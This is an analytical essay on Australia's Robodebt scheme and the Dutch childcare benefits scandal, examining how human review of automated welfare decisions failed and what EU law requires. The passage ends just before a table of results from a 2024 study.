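# Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the claim that human review fails

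## What it means to say that human review fails

Governments use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a benefit, who owes money and whom to investigate. They usually promise that a person will check the software's output. Critics say this promise is empty and often cite two welfare scandals, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, as proof.

Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as their actual income in each one. It used this "income averaging" to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed less than it claimed or nothing. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole year's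 sum over a small mistake, and it wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The two cases people cite to show that human review fails differ in the role that review played. In Robodebt's most automated phase, no official looked at a case before the agency claimed the debt, while Dutch officials decided every application that a risk-scoring model picked out. If human review failed in both cases, "failed" must mean something different in each.

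### Where a person can check

Human review, in the broad sense, is any check by a person on an automated output. People can review a decision before or after it is made, or review the whole system. An argument about one of these kinds of review rarely applies to the others.

Most people think of human review as the work of a case reviewer, an official who examines a single case before the decision takes effect. There is a human in the loop if the system's output has no effect until such a person acts on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the example of a judge who decides whether to follow a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Others use "human in the loop" more loosely. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an inquiry into AI, uses it for "varying degrees" of human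 involvement, so an official who skims a weekly summary might count.

A person can also check a decision afterwards, when somebody appeals or complains. The person harmed by the decision then has to notice that something is wrong and understand it well enough to object. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare lobby, told the inquiry that such people need reasons for the decision, an accurate explanation of how AI contributed to it, a fair chance to challenge it and support in doing so. Even a good appeal system corrects only the decisions that people challenge. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 demands and 10,000 of them are wrong. If 500 of the people who received wrong demands appeal and all of them win, 9,500 wrong demands still stand, even though the appeal body has made no mistakes.

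Institutional oversight examines the whole system instead of individual cases. Parliaments, auditors, ombudsmen and regulators can ask whether an agency should use the tool at all, whether the tool's rule is lawful and how often it errs. The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, proposed a modest version to the same inquiry, in which people would audit automated processes at random and pay special attention to groups who cannot easily get legal help.

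Green concludes from a survey of government policies that human oversight gives a false sense of security, but uses "human oversight" to mean only human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Green's remedy is more human control over the decision to use an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that any proposed human check works, and get public approval before using it. This proposal is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people cannot control these systems.

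### Five ways a check can fail

To say that a check failed leaves open how it failed. Take an invented city that pays rent subsidies and uses software to find tenants whom it has overpaid. The software wrongly marks one tenant as owing money, and the demand goes out. Any of these could be the reason:

1. Nobody checks. The software prints and posts the demand overnight, and the tenant is the first person to read it.
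2. The reviewer lacks the information or the time. An official has four minutes for each file and cannot open the tenant's payslips.
3. The reviewer applies the same wrong rule as the machine. The city's handbook counts student loans as income, though the law does not, so an official redoes the sum by hand and gets the machine's figure.
4. The reviewer sees the error, but the agency ignores the warning. An official reports that the software has mixed up two tenants with the same name, and a manager files the note and lets the demand go.
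5. The reviewer defers to the machine. The payslips on the desk show that the tenant owes nothing, and an official with the time and the power to cancel the demand approves it because the software is usually right.

This kind of deference is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it. The EU's AI Act similarly defines it as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

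Automation bias is the only item on the list that is a finding about human psychology. Even the most alert and stubborn official would have changed the outcome only in the story where the payslips lay open on the desk. When the software posts its own letters, no official reviews them. An official with four minutes and no payslips has too little time and evidence to find the error, and one with the wrong handbook gets the wrong answer even if the arithmetic is flawless. In the story of the two namesakes, somebody had already caught the error. These other failures come from the way an agency designs, staffs and runs its process, and they would happen even if nobody were biased towards machines.

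But they can look identical from outside. If officials approve 98 percent of what the software proposes, the software may be nearly always right. Or the officials may lack time, be using a bad handbook, have learned that objections change nothing, or trust the software too much. To show automation bias, an investigator has to establish that reviewers had the evidence, the time, the right rule and the power to refuse, and accepted the output anyway. An experiment that gave comparable officials the same files with and without the software's answer would be better evidence. An inquiry that starts after the damage and relies on emails, manuals and testimony can seldom make that comparison.

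Automation bias is also hard to separate from working conditions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list design and context among its causes, so an official may rely on the machine because there are only four minutes per file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives a real example in a paper on human oversight. According to Simmons & Simmons' summary, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from using it. Someone who counted only the overrides might have diagnosed automation bias, but the first thing to fix would still be the workload.

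### Why the remedy differs

A remedy for one of these failures can be useless against another. If nobody checks a decision, the agency can appoint a case reviewer or stop automating it. A scandal in which nobody checked is, if anything, an argument for human review.

Reviewers who lack time or information need smaller caseloads and access to the whole file. Better explanations of the machine's output may help less than expected. According to Simmons & Simmons, the EDPS paper warns that an explanation does not necessarily enable an operator to see that a system is wrong for the situation, and may even cause overreliance.

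When reviewers apply the same wrong rule as the machine, adding more reviewers makes matters worse, because each one confirms and approves the error. The rule has to change, and reviewers can rarely change it themselves. That takes a court, an auditor, a minister, or a government lawyer whose advice is taken seriously.

A reviewer whom managers ignore needs the power to stop the decision and a way to raise the problem with someone other than those managers. The EDPS (2025) paper lists mistaken assumptions, including that human operators have the authority to decide and appropriate mechanisms for overriding the system. An EDPS checklist, which the law firm DLA Piper describes, includes user training. It also covers the authority to override, escalation procedures, appeal mechanisms and root-cause analysis after failures, none of which concern the reviewer's state of mind.

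An agency can respond to automation bias by training its officials, having them write down their own view before they see the system's output, or planting known errors in the queue and counting how many they catch. None of these measures helps an official who has been given the wrong handbook. "People cannot do this job" is a serious diagnosis only if officials keep approving the planted errors. In that case, the agency may do better to drop the case reviewer and spend the money on another kind of check.

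### What EU law requires

Two EU provisions dominate the legal debate. The older is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. The last matters most for a benefits agency, since a parliament can pass the authorising law. Suitable safeguards must then be in place, which may include a right to human intervention.

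Article 22 therefore concerns human review at two points. If a person genuinely reviews the case before the decision is made, the decision is not "solely" automated and the article does not apply. If an exception allows full automation, a person may intervene afterwards. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office makes the same distinction, saying that the law requires human intervention in a solely automated system only case by case.

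Under EU guidance, an organisation cannot escape the word "solely" in Article 22 by employing somebody to click "approve". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, repeats the guidance's test that oversight must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". It adds that there is still no full definition of meaningful intervention.

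Of the failures listed, the guidance deals well with a reviewer's lack of power or information, but less well with a wrong rule. An official with full authority and a complete file who diligently applies an unlawful handbook seems to meet the guidance. The same official fails the EDPS's stricter standard, which calls oversight "effective" only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

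Article 22 may yet change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise draft among the member states no longer contained that change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not. The 2016 wording was still the law then.

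The newer provision, Article 14 of the AI Act, covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, meaning the firms or bodies that develop a system or put it on the market, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
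- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 addresses missing information, missing power and deference. On deference, it requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of the bias, and someone who is aware of it may still defer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls much of that context, including caseloads. Article 26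 does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article would correct a handbook that misstates the law.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date get a grace period as long as their design stays the same. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives the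 same two dates and reports that only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by then.

Even when in force, Article 14 might not cover a second Robodebt. The Act governs AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's division of a year's income by 26 seems to fit that description. Neither provision had much effect on what officials did in the two scandals. Australia is outside the EU, and the GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, near the end of the Dutch affair, though an older EU directive already contained a similar right.

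## Robodebt: human checks removed, then partly restored

Australian law sets welfare benefits fortnight by fortnight. People report their earnings every two weeks, and their benefit shrinks as their earnings grow, so that help arrives when they have little or no income. Employers report earnings to the tax office and may give a single sum for the whole financial year. Under Robodebt, officials or software compared the two sets of records. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the agency averaged the employer's sum over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

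### How averaging creates a false debt

This simplified example uses invented rates. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns in a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit, reports that correctly and receives the full A$500 each time, so she owes the government nothing.

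Her employer has told the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. Divided over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, including those when she had no work. On an income of A$1,000 she would have lost half of A$900, or A$450, from each payment. Averaging therefore shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, for a total debt of A$5,850. The agency could add a 10 percent penalty of A$585.

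The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight is false. The same method gives the right answer for somebody who earns a steady wage all year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It accepted averaging as legitimate if other evidence showed that the person's income was regular. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement.

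The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink and devised Robodebt, had evidence against the method before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 percent differed. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) cites page 42 of the Commission's report for this figure. The Attorney-General's Department, which produced the summary, told readers to confirm it against the report itself. The figure counts every difference, however small, so it cannot show how many people owed nothing.

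In 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the report's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Human Services told two ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income as before. Cabinet could have stopped the scheme before it produced any debts, but it approved a plan that the department had misdescribed.

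### What officials did in each phase

Officials had been comparing tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Each year they picked for review the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay details. The officer could raise a debt only after these checks.

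The first phase of Robodebt, a manual programme that began on 1 July 2015, kept the officers but let them treat the tax figure as proof of a debt if the recipient did not answer. The department went ahead even though about 60 percent of the 2,600 people in a pilot that year had not responded to its attempts to reach them, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The Royal Commission found that the manual programme dramatically increased the use of averaging, a year before the department automated the process.

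The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) went live on a small scale in July 2016. From September the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, matching the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. The letters told people to go online. According to the Tasmanian Times reprint, staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off them, and compliance officers had instructions to direct recipients to the website. People who did not reply could get an averaged debt, and so could those who logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual earnings, because nobody had warned them that the department would average the sum. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those subject to the OCI.

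People whom the department had flagged as vulnerable could get a review with help from staff. For the phase as a whole, the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", which AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes from page 477. This phase is therefore not an example of staff deferring to the machine.

After weeks of damaging press coverage, the government restored a human check, at least formally. In February 2017 the OCI became the Employment Income Confirmation programme, in which an official had to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The department also paused averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The Royal Commission accepted that the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, partly wanted a more usable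 system, but found that he also wanted to repair the scheme's image and avoid scrutiny of its fundamentals. The online component had failed so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries.

The extra staff may have helped some people. About 80 percent of the first letters sent between July and December 2016 eventually led to a debt, so about 20 percent did not. Under the new programme, about 48 percent of recipients who got a letter had no debt raised against them. But unfinished reviews may be counted differently in the two figures, and the pause in averaging could explain part of the difference.

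The department continued to use averaging. The programme was renamed again in October 2018, to Check and Update Past Income. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. The OCI figure was higher, at 76 percent, but it is a share of people rather than calculations.

This sequence is the closest thing to an experiment in the Robodebt record. The department used averaging with staff in 2015, almost without them in 2016, and with them again from 2017, and it raised unlawful debts throughout. An official who had no payslips and followed the department's policy would calculate the same false debt as the software, as would any reviewer who applied the same wrong rule. Officers before 2015 were a better safeguard because they had to look for evidence of what a person had actually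 earned. The department brought staff back without restoring that duty, so the central fault remained.

### The people who saw the error

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services during the manual programme, became concerned that the process did not give staff the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt properly. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* also recounts how she raised the use of averaged income with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. She then went to her director and assistant director, but the scheme still expanded.

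On 25 January 2017 the department's secretary, its most senior official, emailed staff to say that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to the secretary that day about her concerns. The Royal Commission found that the secretary's assurance was false and that the secretary failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor understood the problem and reported it to everyone above her, up to the secretary, but she had no power to stop the programme.

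The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had more power than Taylor because it could overturn a debt. But a recipient had to appeal first, and the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum. Some people did appeal, and on 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a recipient had been overpaid. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which the department had the legal power to obtain.

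Human Services did not appeal, and one of its lawyers found no legal error in the ruling. The department corrected the cases it lost but kept averaging other people's income. It justified this by pointing out that not all tribunal members had adopted the same reasoning. But members had little chance to learn of each other's decisions, since the tribunal did not publish first-level welfare rulings and the department did not mention them in later cases. The law required Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when it applied policy. The Royal Commission concluded that Human Services should have referred the rulings to Social Services so that it could consider an appeal.

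When another member ruled against averaging in May 2018, a departmental lawyer noted that appealing would make the question of its legality public. Social Services dropped its appeal. It asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful, and in August received draft advice that it was not. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could examine the whole scheme. He opened an investigation in January 2017, and its scope included whether Robodebt complied with the law. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission found that both departments acted to deceive his office.

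Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff that month and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then obtained a new in-house opinion that averaging was permissible "as a last resort", which cited no statute or case. In February it sent the Ombudsman the new opinion and withheld the old one. But his office had meanwhile received the 2015 minute that referred to a change in the law, and asked again. Social Services then handed over the 2014 advice and said that Human Services had since changed the process so that people could correct the tax figures. That was untrue, because the original plan already let them do so. Human Services avoided inconvenient requests and did not produce draft legal advice of its own.

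The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The investigation might have ended the scheme, but ministers and officials cited the report for years as their best proof that Robodebt was lawful.

Deception explains only part of this. The Royal Commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office for not obtaining its own legal advice and for hesitating to use its powers, even though the departments' answers were plainly incomplete. The departments twice talked the office out of pursuing the question of legality. The second time was in 2019, when the Ombudsman removed a passage on legality from a draft follow-up report after the head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain".

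Two recipients' lawsuits in the Federal Court finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. Ms Masterton sued in February 2019. Human Services recalculated her debt and, after government lawyers warned that she had a good case, tried to end the proceedings on the basis that she owed nothing, before a judge could rule on averaging. The lawyers also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence of a consistent income. Deanna Amato had sued in June, and her case ended in November with a settlement and a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and it closed the scheme in June 2020.

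The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme was budgeted to save A$4.772 billion but left a net loss of about A$565 million. The government settled a further class action, known as Knox, in 2025, and in September 2026 parliament passed a law to facilitate the payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

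### The Royal Commission's two conclusions

On page 488 of its report, the Royal Commission found that Robodebt's automation at the outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". On page 484, it called Robodebt a massive systemic failure on which individual recourse to review "could make no impression". The report can therefore be quoted both to argue for more human review and to argue that such review is useless.

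They are about different checks. The first concerns the OCI, when the department took officials out of the process before a debt arose. This mattered for at least two reasons. Officers could examine only about 20,000 files a year, which limited the number of mistakes, and they could respond to circumstances the software did not cover. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", with its rules fixed until people changed them. But removing officials was one of several factors, and the manual programme had already used averaging on a large scale with officials in place.

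The second conclusion, that appeals by individuals after the decision made "no impression", is a little too strong. The tribunal could cancel the debts that came before it, but most recipients never appealed, and the department applied each ruling it lost only to that case. Masterton and Amato were individuals too, however, and their cases succeeded where the tribunal's rulings had not because they led to authoritative legal advice and a public declaration about averaging itself, which the government could not treat as applying to only one person.

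### Recommendations and what became of them

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider legislating for a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Where agencies automate decisions, the Commission recommended that people have a clear path to a review, that departmental websites explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit the technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability of these systems.

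Neither recommendation requires an official to examine every case before a decision takes effect. Published business rules would have let outside lawyers and statisticians see what was wrong with averaging. The proposed audits might have been less useful against Robodebt's main fault, its unlawfulness, because the recommendation does not list lawfulness among the things to check. Other recommendations address that problem more directly: Cabinet proposals should include any legal advice on whether the law must change, the tribunal's successor should publish significant first-level rulings on social security, and departments should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

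In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted, in full or in principle, all 56 of the recommendations it counted. This committed it to little on the legal framework and the audit body. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that ministers would "consider" both, which was all the Royal Commission had asked.

The general framework was still only a plan in July 2026, when the government promised in its list of AI safety priorities to develop one, led by the Attorney-General. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended the framework three years earlier. Other reforms had moved faster, and Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, credits them with better protection of individual rights.

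On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to regulate significant automated decisions by federal bodies. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main provisions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected and let a human override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems, ban unlawful automation and give the Ombudsman the power to audit. That month OPAX listed the bill as before parliament, with no votes recorded.

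## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: officials decided every selected case

Officials examined the cases in the Dutch scandal, so a lack of human review cannot explain it. The first ruinous repayment demands went out between 2008 and 2010, several years before the benefits agency began to score applications with its risk classification model. The rules officials applied were so strict that a careful check of a parent's file could end as badly as a careless one.

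### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covered up to 96 percent of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for those with high incomes. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, was then part of the tax authority. It paid the benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income, and calculated the final amount afterwards. Parents who had received too much had to repay the difference.

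A slightly wrong estimate would normally have produced a modest debt. The large debts came from the "all-or-nothing" approach, under which a parent who failed to meet one condition lost the right to the whole benefit. In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs €13,000 a year, of which the agency pays €12,000 and the parents must pay €1,000. If the parents pay only €600, leaving them €400 short, the agency reclaims the full €12,000. Poorer parents received larger benefits, so they had more to repay.

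Such mistakes were easy to make because the application form had as many as 70 boxes for each child. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), written answers to the lower house of parliament, members who had investigated the affair listed errors that had cost parents the entire benefit. These included a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a missing signature and a missing address for the child.

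Parents in debt could ask for a payment plan that took account of their means, unless the agency had labelled them as acting with "intent or gross negligence". Those parents had to repay everything within 24 months, and for some the monthly instalment exceeded their income. According to Amnesty International, the agency applied the label by default to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, without checking what they had done. For these parents, the label depended on the size of the debt, not on a risk model or a judgment of the individual case. Officials changed the threshold from time to time to keep their workload manageable.

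### Which cases began with the model

Officials started many investigations themselves. If they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could treat all of its customers as suspects. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, one of the parents, testified to the parliamentary inquiry that produced the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). She said that officials had stopped all her payments at once, without a call or a letter. She later read in her file how officials had discussed the parents who used her childcare provider, and concluded that they had wanted to punish them all.

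Other group investigations began with nationality. According to Amnesty International, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

Officials also used a simple rule called "high benefit, high risk", which selected anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. They had borrowed it from the taxation of business turnover. The rule selected the parents with the lowest incomes when applied to childcare benefit, because they were entitled to the most money.

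The risk classification model was a separate route, which Amnesty International itself calls "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. But there was some overlap between the routes. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the agency's group fraud investigations had not used the model. In April 2022 it corrected this, saying that a screening team had attached the model's risk scores to tips about possible abuse and could pass them on to the investigators. People had already raised these cases before the scores were added, so the model did not select them.

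The inquiry's report often attributes this exchange of data to "CAF" or "the CAF team", the tax authority's unit for suspected organisers of fraud. The Tweede Kamer committee later clarified that in chapter 7 these terms meant the whole approach and everyone who carried it out, in several parts of the tax authority. The chapter is therefore not evidence that one particular team misused the scores.

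### From score to decision

The agency hired the consultancy Deloitte to help develop the model. On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria, which caused a political uproar. Officials responded by finishing, testing and launching the model over one long weekend, from 27 to 30 April. Experienced staff suggested the characteristics to score. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, the agency never tested whether these were valid and reliable signs of risk, and did not assess the effects on privacy.

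The agency describes the monthly procedure in its own study of the selected cases, Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). It ran from April 2013 to November 2019 and covered rent benefit as well as childcare benefit. With some details from Amnesty, the steps were:

1. Before each month's payments, software scored new applications and changes to existing ones. It added up points for several dozen characteristics, some of which weighed more than others. The more an application resembled earlier ones that the agency had classed as incorrect, the higher its score.
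2. The agency sent the applications with the highest scores to manual handling. It approved those with low scores automatically.
3. New applicants received nothing until the check was over. People who already had a benefit and had reported a change continued to receive the old amount.
4. An official compared the application with the legal requirements, often after writing to the applicant for evidence.
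5. The official raised the benefit, reduced it, stopped it or left it unchanged.

An official made each decision, but the score alone delayed new applicants, before any official had opened their file. The model gave officials a reason for suspicion, and they still had to work out what the person was entitled to or owed. Robodebt's software did that calculation automatically.

Amnesty International, relying on the data protection authority's investigation, reports that the official reviewing an application got no information on why it had scored highly. The Tweede Kamer inquiry cites a 2016 Deloitte presentation which noted that agency staff did not understand risk scores well. The agency had separate instructions for handling these cases, so officials presumably knew that the model had selected them. But they could not tell whether the cause was the number of childcare hours, the parent's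 income or the parent's citizenship. They therefore could not focus on the doubtful item or object that the reason for selection was irrelevant or unlawful.

### Nationality in the score and on the screen

One of the characteristics was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. A recently issued citizen service number also raised it, because it suggested that the person had immigrated. Neither affected whether a parent qualified, since foreigners with a valid residence permit could also receive the benefit.

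Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the use of nationality in childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households received. In July 2020 it concluded that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, both in the model and in searches for organised fraud. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for both practices and for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). The violation involving the model lasted at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

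The government told Amnesty in August 2021 that checking for Dutch citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Yet the responsible state secretary had endorsed the authority's conclusions a year earlier, as she recalled in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Amnesty was right to reject the government's argument, because a model that gives non-citizens higher risk scores treats people differently by nationality, even if it does not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

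Human reviewers did not prevent this. The authority found that officials also looked at an applicant's nationality on screen while they handled selected cases. They could have had a lawful reason, because entitlement depended on citizenship or a residence permit. But a cruder use of nationality had been proposed before the model existed, in a 2010 memo to the agency's management. Its sample scoring scheme gave 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one. The Tweede Kamer committee did not investigate officials' intentions, so it could not say whether anyone had meant to discriminate.

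### Two parliamentary investigations

Parliament investigated the affair twice. In July 2020 it appointed a questioning committee, which heard witnesses under oath and reported that December in the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented Injustice". Two ministers of state summarised its findings in the *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). They wrote that many parents had never stood a chance, and that the committee blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. Van Dam, who had chaired the committee, and Omtzigt likewise stressed in *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Van Dam* (2021) that the committee had found all three branches of government to have violated rule-of-law principles.

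Amnesty, citing the committee, describes financial pressure that reached the officials who handled the cases. The tax authority had to show that its detection methods, including the model, recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost, and an official who found nothing wrong with an application brought in no money.

The full inquiry examined how the scandal could have happened. It covered thirty years of fraud policy, held 40 public hearings and reported in February 2024. According to its English summary (House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024), all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens".

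It found that the agency had acted unlawfully and that officials had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. In 2009 a fraud team reported that colleagues could sense something was wrong in some cases but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. The team may have meant suspicious claims rather than unfair demands, but either way officials had to follow their instructions over their own judgment.

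The inquiry criticised the model because its indicators were untested, nothing corrected for bias, and it repeatedly selected the same groups, such as single mothers and people with low incomes. The inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked in practice, because the finance ministry's files lacked the model itself, its input data and the results of its runs. It also found that the agency had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. Deloitte and the agency had designed the model to find applications with errors, but officials used it to fight fraud.

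Parliament also drew criticism for passing poor laws and pressing for tougher action on fraud. The cabinet had left a general hardship clause out of the benefits law, against the advice of the Council of State, and the lower house had hardly discussed the omission. Without such a clause or a clear rule on repayment, the agency had to interpret the law itself and arrived at the all-or-nothing approach.

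The Council of State is also the highest administrative court for these cases, and its judges accepted the agency's interpretation. For years they found a decision disproportionate only if the agency had weighed the interests in a plainly unreasonable way. The inquiry concluded that the administrative courts had known of the harrowing results and ignored them. Parents who appealed therefore got human review from judges who could cancel the debt but applied the same rule as the officials.

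Members of parliament later asked the Tweede Kamer committee whether it had found risk profiles that led to people being registered as fraudsters without any human check. The committee replied that officials had made the benefit decisions in the cases it had examined, but that human involvement had not always led to good decisions. For instance, officials did not always verify entries in the tax authority's register of fraud signals, and the authority used unverified entries to put people on watch lists.

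### What happened to the selected applications

The model sent nearly 93,000 applications to manual handling, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases and made no cut in the rest, so they evidently did not treat selection as proof of a mistake. But the figure does not show how many of the cuts were right, or how many an official would have made without the model's score.

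Applicants filed about 3,700 objections with the agency, roughly one for every 25 selected applications, and 334 appeals with the courts. Many of the objections may have had merit. In the 1,200 model-selected files that Dienst Toeslagen later sampled, 102 people had objected or asked for a revision, and the agency had sided with 65 of them.

Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government's recovery organisation has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. They are a minority of the tens of thousands of parents affected. The model may not have caused their problems, because they may have come to the agency's attention in other ways. The figure also does not measure all the harm the model did, because most of the selected applications were for rent benefit, which the recovery scheme does not cover.

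### The 2024 study of manual handling

In December 2024 the agency published a comparison of 2,400 files. The model had selected half of them and other checks had selected the rest, with each half split equally between childcare and rent benefit. Each of the four groups of 600 contained 100 cases in which officials had stopped the benefit, 100 with a large reduction, 100 with a smaller one, 100 with no change, 100 with an increase and 100 involving recognised victims. Agency staff who had never handled cases from the model recorded what their colleagues had done, without judging it. Two outside professors supervised the work.

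The comparison files for childcare benefit came from the "high benefit, high risk" selection. Those for rent benefit concerned people whom an official had flagged during an earlier check, so that any later change went to manual handling. The main counts, out of 600 in each column, were:

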